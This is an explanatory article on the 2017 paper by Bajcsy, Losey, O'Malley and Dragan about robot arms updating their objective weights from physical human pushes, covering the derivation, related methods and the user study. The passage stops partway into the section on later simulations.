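# Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction: the 2017 Paper by Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan

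## Pushing a robot arm: disturbance or correction

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) is a robotics paper about what a robot arm should do after a person pushes it. Its authors are Andrea Bajcsy and Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, and Dylan Losey and Marcia O'Malley of Rice University. They presented it at the first Conference on Robot Learning, in Mountain View, California, in November 2017. They proposed that the arm should treat the push as evidence that its objective is wrong, revise that objective immediately, and change how it finishes its current task.

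The paper opens with the example of a robot carrying someone's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. The robot carries the mug so high that it will break if it slips, so the person pushes the robot's hand down towards the table and lets go. Under the usual control methods, the hand then goes back up, and the person has to keep pushing it down until the mug reaches the table.

### Why the arm goes back up

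The usual method is impedance control, which makes an arm yield to contact as if springs and dampers tied it to its planned path. The plan gives a position and velocity for every joint at every moment. At each instant the motors apply the torque

$$u_R = K_R\,(q_R - q) + B_R\,(\dot q_R - \dot q)$$

where $q$ is where the joints are, $q_R$ is where the plan puts them, and the dots mark velocities. The stiffness $K_R$ is the spring: the further the arm is from its plan, the harder the motors pull it back. The damping $B_R$ resists differences in speed, so that the arm doesn't bounce. (The 2017 paper prints the stiffness term with $q$ and $q_R$ swapped, which would drive the arm away from its path. The journal version, by Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), *Physical Interaction as Communication*, has the sign right.)

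To see what happens to the mug, write $e = q - q_R$ for the arm's deviation from its plan and $u_H$ for the person's push. In its fuller form, with a desired inertia $M_R$, impedance control makes the deviation obey

$$M_R\,\ddot e + B_R\,\dot e + K_R\,e = u_H$$

Under a steady push, the deviation settles at $u_H / K_R$. If the hand behaves like a vertical spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre (an invented figure), a downward push of 20 newtons holds the mug 10 centimetres below its planned height. When the person lets go, the right-hand side of the equation becomes zero, and the deviation decays to zero like that of a damped spring. The arm rises back to the planned height because no term in the control law lets a push change the plan.

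This goes back to the architecture that Hogan assumed in *Impedance Control* (1985), the paper that set out the approach. A high-level supervisor plans the movement and sends commands to a lower-level controller. The supervisor does not use sensor data to change those commands during the movement, so only the lower-level controller responds to a push.

Bajcsy et al. (2017) complain that robots treat pushes as "disturbances", meaning that the arm yields and then carries on as planned. They are not accusing impedance control of fighting the person. Hogan aimed to give the arm a chosen response to outside forces, and Hogan and Buerger (2005), in *Impedance and Interaction Control*, wrote that treating contact purely as a disturbance to reject "does not seem promising", partly because contact forces can exceed what the robot can produce.

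This is tiring for the person. In a comparison experiment in *A Null Space Compliance Approach for Maintaining Safety and Tracking Performance* (2025), the force needed to hold a tool in place against a classical impedance controller rose about threefold, to a peak of 60 newtons, and the contact lasted only about three seconds. Impedance control is still standard, though. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), a review of contact between people and humanoid robots, describes it as essential. The humanoid controller in *CEER* (2026) uses the same spring-and-damper law and models outside contact as a "spring-like disturbance".

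### Objectives, features and weights

The planned path comes from an objective, which here means a reward function that the robot tries to maximise. Bajcsy and colleagues wrote it as

$$r = \theta \cdot \phi - \lambda\,\lVert u_H \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of features, measurable aspects of the motion such as the mug's height above the table or its tilt. The features depend on the robot's state $x$ (its position and velocity) and can also depend on the torques that the robot and the person apply. The weights $\theta$ set how much each feature matters and whether more of it is better or worse. The last term penalizes human effort, so a robot that needs a lot of pushing scores badly even if the mug ends up in the right place.

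A trajectory $\xi$ is a sequence of states. Its feature counts, $\Phi(\xi) = \sum_t \phi(x^t)$, are the sums of each feature over those states, and the task part of its reward is $\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$. Two different trajectories with the same feature counts therefore have the same task reward.

A robot can plan well and still carry the mug too high, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the robot compares two paths on two features, height and speed. The low path is longer, so the arm must move faster to arrive on time.

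| Path | Height count | Speed count | Reward with weights (0, −1) | Reward with weights (−1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 3.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| Low | 1.5 | 1.4 | −1.4 | −2.9 |

A robot with the first set of weights puts no value on keeping the mug low, so it correctly picks the high path. The person wants the low path, which is best under the second set. A better planner would not help, because the high path is already the best one for the robot's weights.

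It can be hard to give a robot the right weights by hand. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of motorway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane choice and more. Abbeel and Ng were both competent drivers, but they did not believe they could write down the weights for "driving well". Showing someone how to drive is much easier than specifying those weights.

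Inferring an objective from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, identified the central difficulty that many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes any behaviour optimal. Abbeel and Ng partly avoided this problem by using feature counts. If the robot's expected counts are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, then for any weights of length at most 1 its expected reward is also within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, because reward is linear in the counts. The robot can therefore perform about as well as the expert without recovering the expert's true weights. But this result needs demonstrations of the whole task, and a push on a moving arm provides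 much less information.

### Acting when part of the state is hidden

In the mug example, the person knows the true weights $\theta$, but the robot has only an estimate. Bajcsy and colleagues treated this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of choosing actions without seeing everything that matters.

A Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and rewards. The decision-maker in an ordinary one always knows the current state, but in a POMDP it has only observations that depend on the state. It uses them to maintain a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a small example with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move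 succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way. If an agent starts with equal belief in the three ordinary squares, moves east and does not see the goal, its beliefs in squares one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736, so it is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, even though both observations were the same.

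For the robot arm, the hidden part of the state is $\theta$. The robot knows its own position and velocity, and its observations are the person's pushes. After a push, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \;\propto\; P(u_H \mid x, u_R; \theta)\; b_{\text{old}}(\theta)$$

The first factor is the observation model, the probability that a person with objective $\theta$ would push in this way at this moment. It makes the distinction between "disturbance" and "correction" precise. As Losey and colleagues point out, a robot that treats pushes as random disturbances is using a uniform observation model, under which every push is equally likely whatever the person wants. The factor is then the same for every $\theta$, so the robot's belief doesn't change. It has no reason to replan, and it moves the mug back up. If people are more likely to make pushes that lead to high reward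 under their own objective, a downward push raises the probability of every $\theta$ that favours a low mug.

So impedance control alone is one way to respond to a push in this model, and a sensible one if pushes really are noise. Unusually, a push in this model both moves the arm and gives the robot information, and it also reduces the reward through the effort term. A robot that included the pushes' movement of the arm in its plans might come to rely on the person to move it, which the authors did not want.

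Formulating the problem as a POMDP doesn't solve it. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, recalls that POMDPs had a reputation for needing too much computation to be practical for robots, though approximate solvers based on sampling have improved enormously since the early 2000s. An arm with seven joints and continuous weights has to respond to a person's push in well under a second. Bajcsy and colleagues said they did not intend to run a standard solver. They used the POMDP to define the best response to a push, then approximated that response with a much simpler rule for updating the weights.

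### The argument

Stated as premises, the case for learning from a push goes like this:

1. The robot's path is optimal for the objective it has.
2. The person intervenes on purpose, because the robot is doing something wrong.
3. If the person needed to intervene, then the robot's objective is not quite right.
4. So the push carries information about the right objective, and the robot should use it.

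The first premise is nearly true by construction, since the planner searches for the path with the highest reward. But fast trajectory planners search locally, so they can settle on a path that is better only than nearby paths. Someone who pushes an arm off a path like that may be correcting the search, even if the weights are right. The third premise follows from the first two, but the objective can be wrong without any error in the weights, because the robot may lack the feature that the person cares about.

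The argument rests mostly on the second premise, which later work tests. In their introduction, Bajcsy and colleagues write that interventions are "often intentional", but a few lines later they drop the "often" and write that "because pHRI is intentional, it is also informative" (pHRI is physical human-robot interaction). A robot that treats every push as deliberate will also learn from accidental bumps. The 2021 journal version makes the claim conditional, so that interaction is informative *when* it is intentional, and adds a way to limit what the robot learns from imperfect pushes. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) also keeps the "often".

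Even a deliberate push may be clumsy. Someone who means only to lower the mug may also tilt it, and the step from premise 3 to the conclusion needs the push to point at least roughly towards what the person wants. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) offers the everyday analogy of grabbing a friend's hand when the friend is about to spill a drink. The friend understands at once, but can draw on knowledge of drinks, carpets and you, while the robot has only a force reading and a short list of features.

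### What already existed in 2017

Much of the machinery was already available in 2017, in separate lines of work.

One line of research dealt with reacting safely to contact. It included impedance control, robots that stop on contact, go limp except for holding up their own weight, or change the timing of their path, and methods that let a person and a robot trade the lead while moving something together. All of these work in real time, but none changes the robot's model of the task. *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), also by Losey and O'Malley, came closest to learning. In its method, a push moves the arm and also bends a stretch of the planned path ahead. People using a haptic device (a motorised handle that pushes back) exerted less force and performed better than with impedance control alone. But the bent stretch rejoins the original path after a fixed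 time, and the robot doesn't infer why the person pushed.

Other researchers had robots learn a general objective from corrections and use it on the next attempt. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, studied household and grocery-checkout tasks. In one example, the robot plans to carry a knife close to a flower. The user takes hold of the arm, which becomes weightless, and moves one point of the planned path further from the flower. The robot then adjusts the weights in a linear score much like $\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$. The user only has to show a slightly better path, not the best one. However, the robot improves only on the next trajectory, and users would normally view a proposed path in a simulator before deciding how to correct it, rather than push on the arm in the middle of a task.

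Shared autonomy had the opposite strength. A person steers a robot through a joystick or similar device, and the robot infers their goal and helps them reach it. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, had already framed this as a POMDP in which the person's goal is hidden. Each input shifts the probabilities over a fixed set of goals, such as objects to grasp, and the arm adjusts at once. In their user study, people finished faster and with less input, though many preferred a simpler method that left them more control. Such a system infers where the hand should end up, but it can't represent a preference about how to get there, such as keeping the mug low on the way to the table.

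The 2017 paper combined the general objective from one line of work with the timing of the other, so the robot learns weights on arbitrary given features from pushes while the task is still running. This is harder than inferring a goal because the robot can no longer calculate, with little computation, how good each push would be under every possible objective. The advantage over bending the path is that a corrected weight applies to the rest of the task. In an example from Losey and colleagues, when a person pushes the arm closer to one table, the arm also passes closer to a second table without another push.

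Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan supplied the relevant features by hand, tested the method on ten people, and described the result as "a first step towards learning robot objectives online".

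## How one push changes the robot's objective

When someone pushes the mug down, the robot measures a few extra torques at its joints. It has to turn those into new weights fast enough to change the rest of the movement.

### The ideal response

Bajcsy and colleagues defined the state of their POMDP as the pair $(x, \theta)$, where $x$ is the arm's position and velocity and $\theta$ is the person's true weights. The robot's actions are its torques $u_R$. The arm moves under the combined torque $u_R + u_H$, and $\theta$ stays constant during the task.

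The observation model has to give the probability of each push from a person with given weights. They chose

$$P(u_H \mid x, u_R; \theta) = \frac{e^{Q(x,\,u_R+u_H;\,\theta)}}{\int e^{Q(x,\,u_R+\tilde u;\,\theta)}\,d\tilde u}$$

$Q$ is the total reward from applying the combined torque now and acting optimally afterwards. A person is about 2.7 times as likely to make one push as another if its $Q$ is 1 higher, and about 20 times as likely if its $Q$ is 3 higher. So people usually push in a useful direction, and large mistakes are rarer than small ones. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, used the same kind of model for whole demonstrations. They note that under this model the expert is more consistent when the stakes are high and more random when all the options have similar value.

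"Acting optimally afterwards" implies that the robot will know $\theta$ from the next moment on, so the person in this model pushes only to improve the motion and never exaggerates a push to teach the robot. Losey and colleagues later remarked in a footnote that the most general version of the problem is a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, the subject of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) by Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan. In that game only the person knows the parameters of the reward, and a solution gives the best behaviour for both players. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found that the person in their solutions does teach, and that the robot interprets the behaviour that way. But the game is even harder to solve. The earlier method treated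 it as a POMDP and needed a number of actions exponential in the size of the reward parameter space, which Malik and colleagues reduced by an exponential factor. The 2017 model fixes the person's behaviour in advance with the $e^Q$ rule, so only the robot's behaviour has to be computed.

That half is still too hard to solve. It involves 14 numbers for the position and velocity of a seven-joint arm, plus one unknown weight per feature. Losey and colleagues cite a 2017 solver that could not find an exact solution within a second for a toy problem with four state dimensions.

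### What the robot gives up to respond in time

The authors began with the QMDP approximation from *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). The robot plans as if it will learn $\theta$ exactly at the next step, so it can compute an action's $Q$ for each possible $\theta$ and average the results, weighted by its current belief. This separates the problem into choosing actions under the current belief and updating the belief after each push. It also means the robot plans as though it were alone, so it never relies on the person to move the arm. However, the robot doesn't deliberately act to gather information. A robot unsure whether the mug's height matters could lower the mug a little early on and see whether the person objects, but a QMDP robot has no reason to try this because it plans as if its uncertainty will disappear anyway.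 *Partial Observability*, lecture slides for Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, lists the same limitation but adds that the method can work surprisingly well.

Next, they replaced the belief with a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single most probable value of the weights. The robot then has no record of how uncertain the estimate is. If one hesitant push and fifty firm ones produce the same $\hat\theta$, the robot behaves the same way afterward in both cases.

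Finally, they replaced policies with trajectories. A policy gives an action for every state the arm could be in, while a trajectory is just one path from start to goal, and an optimizer can find a good one quickly:

$$\xi_R = \arg\max_\xi\; \hat\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

The robot loses less than it might seem by keeping only the MAP estimate, the most probable weights. The reward is linear in the weights, so the expected reward of a fixed path depends only on their average, and planning with the full belief would pick the same path as planning with that average. The average can differ from the most probable weights if the belief is lopsided. The full belief would still have helped the robot decide how much to learn from the next push.

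Trajectories also replace policies in the observation model. Computing $Q$ for even one candidate $\theta$ requires finding the optimal behaviour under that $\theta$, whereas summing the features along a known path is easy. So the robot first estimates which path the person wanted, then infers which weights would make someone want it. The authors say that learning preferences about the timing of a motion would require a different way of estimating the path, or a return to policies.

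### From a push to an intended path

The robot computes the intended trajectory $\xi_H$ by bending its own plan:

$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U_H$$

$U_H$ is a list with one entry for each moment of the path. The entry for the current moment is the person's push, and the rest are zero. The number $\mu$ sets how far a given push bends the path, and the matrix $A$ sets the shape of the bend.

The formula is the solution to a small optimization problem. Write $d = \xi - \xi_R$ for the change in the path, and suppose that the robot wants to go along with the push without distorting its plan too much. It can minimize

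$$\tfrac12\, d^\top A\, d - \mu\, U_H^\top d$$

and setting the gradient to zero gives $A d = \mu U_H$. So $A$ defines which changes count as large. If $A$ is the identity matrix, only the pushed point moves, which leaves a spike in the path. If $A$ penalizes differences between neighbouring points, they move too.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a path with five points, all 40 cm above the table. The two endpoints are fixed and the three between them can move. Let $A$ measure half the sum of squared height steps between neighbours, so that

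$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} = \frac14 \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

A downward push $u$ at the middle point, with $\mu u = -10$, changes the three heights by $-10$ times the middle column of $A^{-1}$. The changes are $(-5, -10, -5)$, so the intended path is $(35, 30, 35)$. If $A$ were the identity matrix, the intended path would be $(40, 30, 40)$.

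This construction adapts Losey and O'Malley's deformation method. In their version, the robot predicts that the current force will continue over the whole stretch being bent. In place of $A$, they use a matrix that penalizes jerk (the rate of change of acceleration), because smooth human reaching movements keep jerk low. They also fix the velocity at both ends of the stretch so that the person feels no sudden jump in force. The 2017 paper uses a matrix based on acceleration, while the 2021 journal version reports one based on velocity, even though the two papers share a user study. More importantly, Losey and O'Malley's robot follows the bent path, while the robot here uses it only as evidence about $\theta$.

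The robot guesses $\xi_H$ with a fixed calculation that does not use $\theta$, so two people who push identically for different reasons produce the same $\xi_H$. A poor choice of $A$ or $\mu$ can also misrepresent a sensible push.

### From an intended path to new weights

The simplified observation model favours intended paths that score well under the person's weights and stay close to the current plan:

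$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_H) - \lambda\lVert \xi_H - \xi_R\rVert^2}}{\int e^{\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi) - \lambda\lVert \xi - \xi_R\rVert^2}\, d\xi}$$

The paper uses the squared change in the path to approximate squared effort, since a harder push bends the path further. The denominator is an integral over every path the person might have wanted, which the robot can't compute exactly.

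Laplace's method approximates an integral like this by replacing the exponent with a quadratic around one point, which turns the integrand into a Gaussian. Bajcsy and colleagues expanded around $\xi_R$, where the exponent equals $\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_R)$, and arrived at

$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) \approx e^{\theta\cdot[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)] - \lambda\lVert \xi_H - \xi_R\rVert^2}$$

For the prior they used a Gaussian centred on the robot's initial weights $\hat\theta^0$, with variance $\alpha$. They also assumed that observations at different time steps are independent given $\theta$, so their log-probabilities add up. The effort terms do not contain $\theta$ and drop out. The MAP estimate after time $t$ therefore maximizes

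$$\theta \cdot \sum_{\tau=0}^{t} \big[\Phi(\xi_H^\tau) - \Phi(\xi_R^\tau)\big] - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert \theta - \hat\theta^0 \rVert^2$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives $\hat\theta^0$ plus $\alpha$ times the sum. Each new time step adds one more term, so the robot can store its latest estimate and apply

$$\hat\theta^{t+1} = \hat\theta^t + \alpha\big[\Phi(\xi_H^t) - \Phi(\xi_R^t)\big]$$

If the intended path has more of some feature than the planned path, the weight on that feature goes up. The step size $\alpha$ is the variance of the prior, so a large $\alpha$ moves the weights far from their initial values after little evidence.

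In the illustration, the single feature is minus the summed height of the three free points, and the robot also has a fixed penalty of half the sum of the squared height steps. The feature's weight starts at 0, so a flat path is best. The push raises the feature by 20, from −120 to −100. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the weight rises from 0 to 5. The best path for a weight $\theta$ lies below the flat one by $\theta A^{-1}(1,1,1)^\top = \theta\,(1.5, 2, 1.5)$, so the robot's new plan is $(32.5, 30, 32.5)$, a rounder curve than the path it inferred from the push.

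Suppose that the person is still pushing equally hard at the next time step:

| | Weight | Planned heights (cm) | Intended heights (cm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the first step | 0 | 40, 40, 40 | 35, 30, 35 |
| At the second step | 5 | 32.5, 30, 32.5 | 27.5, 20, 27.5 |
| After the second step | 10 | 25, 20, 25 | – |

The change in the robot's objective depends on how long the person pushes as well as how hard, because the method assumes that pushes at different time steps are independent. A one-second push is probably a single decision, but the robot counts it as new evidence at every time step.

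### What the Laplace step leaves out

The Gaussian integral actually has two more factors, which the 2017 formula omits. Let $g$ be the gradient of $\theta\cdot\Phi$ at $\xi_R$, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the whole exponent there. Up to a constant, the full approximation is

$$\log P \approx \theta\cdot[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)] - \lambda\lVert \xi_H - \xi_R\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\, g^\top H^{-1} g + \tfrac12 \log\lvert -H\rvert$$

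The term with $g$ is zero if $\xi_R$ is optimal for the $\theta$ being tested. The robot planned $\xi_R$ to be optimal for its current estimate $\hat\theta$, but the update compares $\hat\theta$ with other values of $\theta$, for which $g$ is generally not zero. The last term also depends on $\theta$, unless the features are linear in the path.

Levine and Koltun keep both terms, but they expand around the demonstrated path. In their version, a reward function is more likely if the demonstration is near a peak of the reward (small $g$) and the peak is steep (large negative $H$). Computing this likelihood directly takes time cubic in the length of the path, but they reduce this to linear time by approximating the dynamics.

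How much does it matter? In the illustration the feature is linear, so only the $g$ term counts. With it restored, the robot should maximize

$$20\,\theta - 2\,\theta^2 - \tfrac{c}{2}\,\theta^2$$

where $c$ lies between 0 and 5, depending on how heavily $\lambda$ penalizes effort. The best weight is $20/(4+c)$. That is between 2.2 and 5, while the simplified rule always gives 5. So here the simplified robot learns up to about twice as much from the first push as it should under its own observation model.

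A smaller $\alpha$ could correct that first update, but it can't fix the later ones. In the simplified formula, the evidence from pushes is linear in $\theta$, so it shifts the Gaussian prior without narrowing it. Even if the robot kept a full belief, the variance would still be $\alpha$ after a hundred pushes. The omitted $g$ term would narrow the belief with each push, so later pushes would count for less. The robot therefore keeps no record of its uncertainty because of the Laplace step as well as the MAP estimate.

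### Where the rule had appeared before

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, had already published almost the same update, with a step size of 1, called the Preference Perceptron. In their main example, a search engine shows a ranking, the user's clicks imply a somewhat better one, and the weights change by the difference in features between the two. Jain and colleagues used this update on robot arms, with a hand-corrected waypoint in place of the clicks.

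In coactive learning, if each correction achieves at least a fixed fraction of the possible improvement, judged by the user's own utility, then the average shortfall from the best result over $T$ rounds has an upper bound proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Corrections that miss this standard add to the bound. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked the assumption on search data from 16 students, and the ranking inferred from clicks was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Bajcsy and colleagues don't prove a similar bound for pushes. For this one to apply, $\xi_H$ would have to be a real improvement by the person's own weights, but the robot partly constructs $\xi_H$ itself.

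The other closely related method is in *Maximum Margin Planning*, by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), who wanted outdoor mobile robots to learn route costs from example paths. It looks for weights under which the example scores better than every alternative by a margin, which must be larger for alternatives that differ more from the example. At each update, the robot plans a path with a bonus for differing from the example, then moves the weights towards the example's features and away from the planned path's. It also shrinks the weights slightly. Without the bonus and the shrinkage, and with $\xi_H$ as the example, this update is the 2017 rule.

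Treating a correction as an example of ideal behaviour can make learning worse. Jain and colleagues tested an online version of maximum margin planning that did this, and it ranked trajectories much worse than the coactive update because it accumulated contradictory examples. The 2017 rule needs only the difference between two paths, so it does not fit every past $\xi_H$ as if it were perfect.

*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the coactive update in another way, as a gradient step on a loss that penalizes the robot for scoring its own action above the teacher's. In 2017, Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledged the overlap with coactive learning and maximum margin planning. They claimed that two things were new, deriving the rule from a model of physical interaction and using it during the task.

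### Replanning while the person pushes

At each time step with a push, the robot deforms its plan to get $\xi_H$, updates $\hat\theta$, and replans. It then tracks the new $\xi_R$ with the same spring-like impedance controller. Losey and colleagues point out that two older methods are special cases of this loop. Impedance control is the case where the robot never updates $\hat\theta$, and trajectory deformation is the case where it adopts $\xi_H$ as its plan without learning from it.

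According to the journal version, the implementation always replans the whole path from the original start. This takes extra computation because it includes the part the arm has already travelled, which the robot no longer needs. In their 2018 Robohub article, Bajcsy and colleagues instead describe the more obvious method of replanning from the arm's current position to the goal.

Bajcsy and colleagues had the robot replan from the start so that the arm's resistance would show the person how far the plan still was from where they were holding the arm. If every new plan began at the arm's current position, the arm would always be exactly on its plan. The spring would never stretch, and the person could push the arm anywhere without feeling resistance. They would then have no easy way to tell what the robot was planning or whether it needed more correction.

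This also limits the effect of a long push. In the illustration, a person who keeps pushing with the same force lowers the middle of the path to 20 cm and would lower it further. Someone who instead holds the mug steady at 30 cm feels the spring resist less as the planned path drops toward their hand. Once the path reaches 30 cm, the measured force falls to zero and the weight stops changing.

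## What the user study and simulations showed

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a JACO2, a seven-joint arm made by Kinova. They recruited five men and five women aged 18 to 34 from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. None had used the robot before.

Each person worked with a version of the robot that learned from pushes during the task and a version that used plain impedance control. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either one.

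Participants did a warm-up, in which the arm carried a cup too close to their body, and then three tasks. In the first task, the robot's objective gave no weight to keeping the cup upright, so a full cup might spill. In the second, the robot carried the cup too high above the table, and in the third, it carried the cup over a laptop. Each trajectory lasted 15 seconds. Each participant attempted every task twice with each version, for a total of 120 attempts.

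People might disagree about how low a cup should be, and the researchers could not observe anyone's private preferences, so they set the true objective themselves. They showed participants the robot's original path and the desired one, and asked them to get the desired behaviour with as little pushing as possible.

### Less pushing and a better path

The authors measured the person's effort (the total absolute torque applied during the attempt), the time spent in contact with the arm, and the task cost. The task cost covered only the feature that needed correcting, and was the difference between its value on the actual path and on the ideal one.

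They compared the two robot versions with an analysis of variance. Its $F$ statistic compares the variation due to the robot version with the leftover variation, so a value near 1 means no visible effect. The last column below, calculated from $F$, gives the variation due to the robot version as a share of the two combined.

| Measure | F(1,116) | p | Share of variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
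| Effort | 86.29 | < 0.0001 | 43% |
| Interaction time | 75.52 | < 0.0001 | 39% |
| Task cost | 21.85 | < 0.0001 | 16% |

All three differences favoured learning. With the learning robot, participants pushed less and still got closer to the path they had seen, so both effort and cost fell. The drop in cost matters because someone who has to push as little as possible against a spring can also save effort by giving up sooner and accepting a worse path.

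People did slightly better on their second attempt with impedance control but not with learning, though the difference was marginal. Bajcsy and colleagues suggest that impedance control may be easier to get used to. The learning robot may also have left less room for improvement.

The 116 in these tests looks too large. Two versions of the robot and two attempts give four condition means, and 120 attempts minus four is 116. This arithmetic suggests that the analysis treated every attempt as a separate observation, even though each person made twelve of them. However, the paper describes a repeated-measures analysis, which would normally keep track of who made each attempt. Twelve attempts by one person tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information about people in general than single attempts by twelve people would.

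A comparison based on ten people's averages would have 9 degrees of freedom for error, as the paper's survey tests do. Using 9 degrees of freedom instead of 116 for the weakest result, $F = 21.85$, raises $p$ from below 0.0001 to about 0.001. This is only a rough check, because a proper reanalysis would also change $F$, and could raise or lower it. The effort and time results probably hold, but the printed p-values overstate the strength of the evidence from ten people. For their second user study, however, Losey and colleagues included the participant as a random effect in the model.

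### Understood, but not more predictable

After working with each version, participants also rated it from 1 to 7 in a survey. Higher scores are better, so a high effort score means that the robot needed little effort from the participant.

| Scale | Impedance | Learning | F(1,9) | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | 1.70 | 5.10 | 118.56 | < 0.0001 |
| Effort | 1.25 | 5.10 | 85.25 | < 0.0001 |
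| Collaboration | 1.80 | 4.80 | 55.86 | < 0.0001 |
| Easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.06 | 0.82 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because one of its statements was "The robot learned from my corrections", and the impedance robot could not learn. A low score there mostly confirms that people noticed. The collaboration scores are more informative, since a robot can learn and still be unpleasant to work with.

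The authors had also expected participants to find the learning robot more predictable, but they didn't. A second question, about whether the robot's responses were surprising, also showed no significant difference ($p$ = 0.37). One participant wrote that the robot "seemed to quickly figure out what I cared about". Another found that after a hard enough push the robot would sometimes "fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly.

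An impedance-controlled arm errs predictably, returning to its path when the person lets go, whereas the learning arm's next move depends on a weight the person can't see. The "other mode" may also be real. In the earlier two-path example, with the speed weight fixed at −1, the robot prefers the high path until the height weight falls below about −0.27, then switches to the low path. Several pushes can therefore change the weight without visibly changing the plan, and one more can switch the robot to the low path. This explanation fits the comment well, but the paper doesn't test it.

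A robot arm can learn from pushes and still be predictable. In *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, Losey and O'Malley (2019) tested a related method in which pushes directly adjust the parameters of the path, with no replanning. In their experiment, the path changed smoothly with those parameters. Twelve people rated the method 5.8 out of 7 for predictability, compared with 4.0 for a robot that handed over control during contact and 3.7 for one that bent its path locally. The participants had help from a screen that showed the correct trajectory and the robot's current state.

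### What the experiment left out

The biggest weakness is the baseline, impedance control, which can't improve during a task. Beating it shows that the robot learned something useful from real, clumsy human pushes, which was worth showing because the derivation relies on a simplified model of how people push. But the comparison doesn't show that this way of learning is better than another, or that changing the objective is better than changing only the path.

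The learning problem was also about as simple as possible. The robot knew two features, velocity and the one that mattered for the task, and a single weight described the trade-off between them. If a person accidentally tilted the cup while lowering it in the table task, the robot could not learn a wrong weight for tilt because it had none, and the cost measure ignored tilt too. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledged that real objectives have more features and that the robot would have to work out which one a push was meant to correct.

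More features also make planning slower. In 2019, Losey and O'Malley wrote that the 2017 approach was limited in practice to a few features and simple tasks, because planning an optimal path in more complex settings takes longer than a second. Even in their simple simulation of a two-joint arm stirring, replanning took about 86 milliseconds per update, while their own method took 0.022 milliseconds.

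Participants in the study did not teach the robot their own preferences. The paper's discussion describes them teaching it "according to their preferences", but the experimenters had chosen these preferences and had just shown them to participants on a simulated arm. Someone who has seen the desired motion knows when to push, in which direction and when to stop, whereas a person at home may have only a vague sense that the mug is too high, and may change their mind halfway to the table. Researchers still choose the preferences for participants, and for the same reason. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) fixed the "true" preference for each task in advance to keep conditions consistent across participants, who corrected the robot by typing.

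Participants also knew that the robot would be wrong every time. No condition gave it the right objective from the start, so the study couldn't measure how often people push a robot that is already doing the task correctly. The study assumed that pushes are intentional and measured the benefit of having the robot treat them that way.

Ten technically trained people from one university are a narrow sample, though small samples remain common in this field. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), 12 participants taught a real robot arm. By contrast, Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people and tested the learned models on participants whose data was not used in training.

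The main result has some independent support. *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, by Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons, tested a different learning method on a seven-joint Kuka arm. As in the 2017 study, the comparison was with a robot that used impedance control and couldn't learn. The eight participants spent less time correcting the robot when it learned from their pushes, in tasks that involved inserting a peg, pouring, and drawing on a whiteboard.

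### Simulations against stronger alternatives

The 2021 journal version added simulations that fill two of the gaps. To fill one of them, Losey and colleagues tested how much the approximations worsen the results, using a simulated point that moves in a plane from a fixed start to a fixed goal. At first the robot's objective includes only path length, so it plans a straight line, while the simulated person wants the cup closer to the table.

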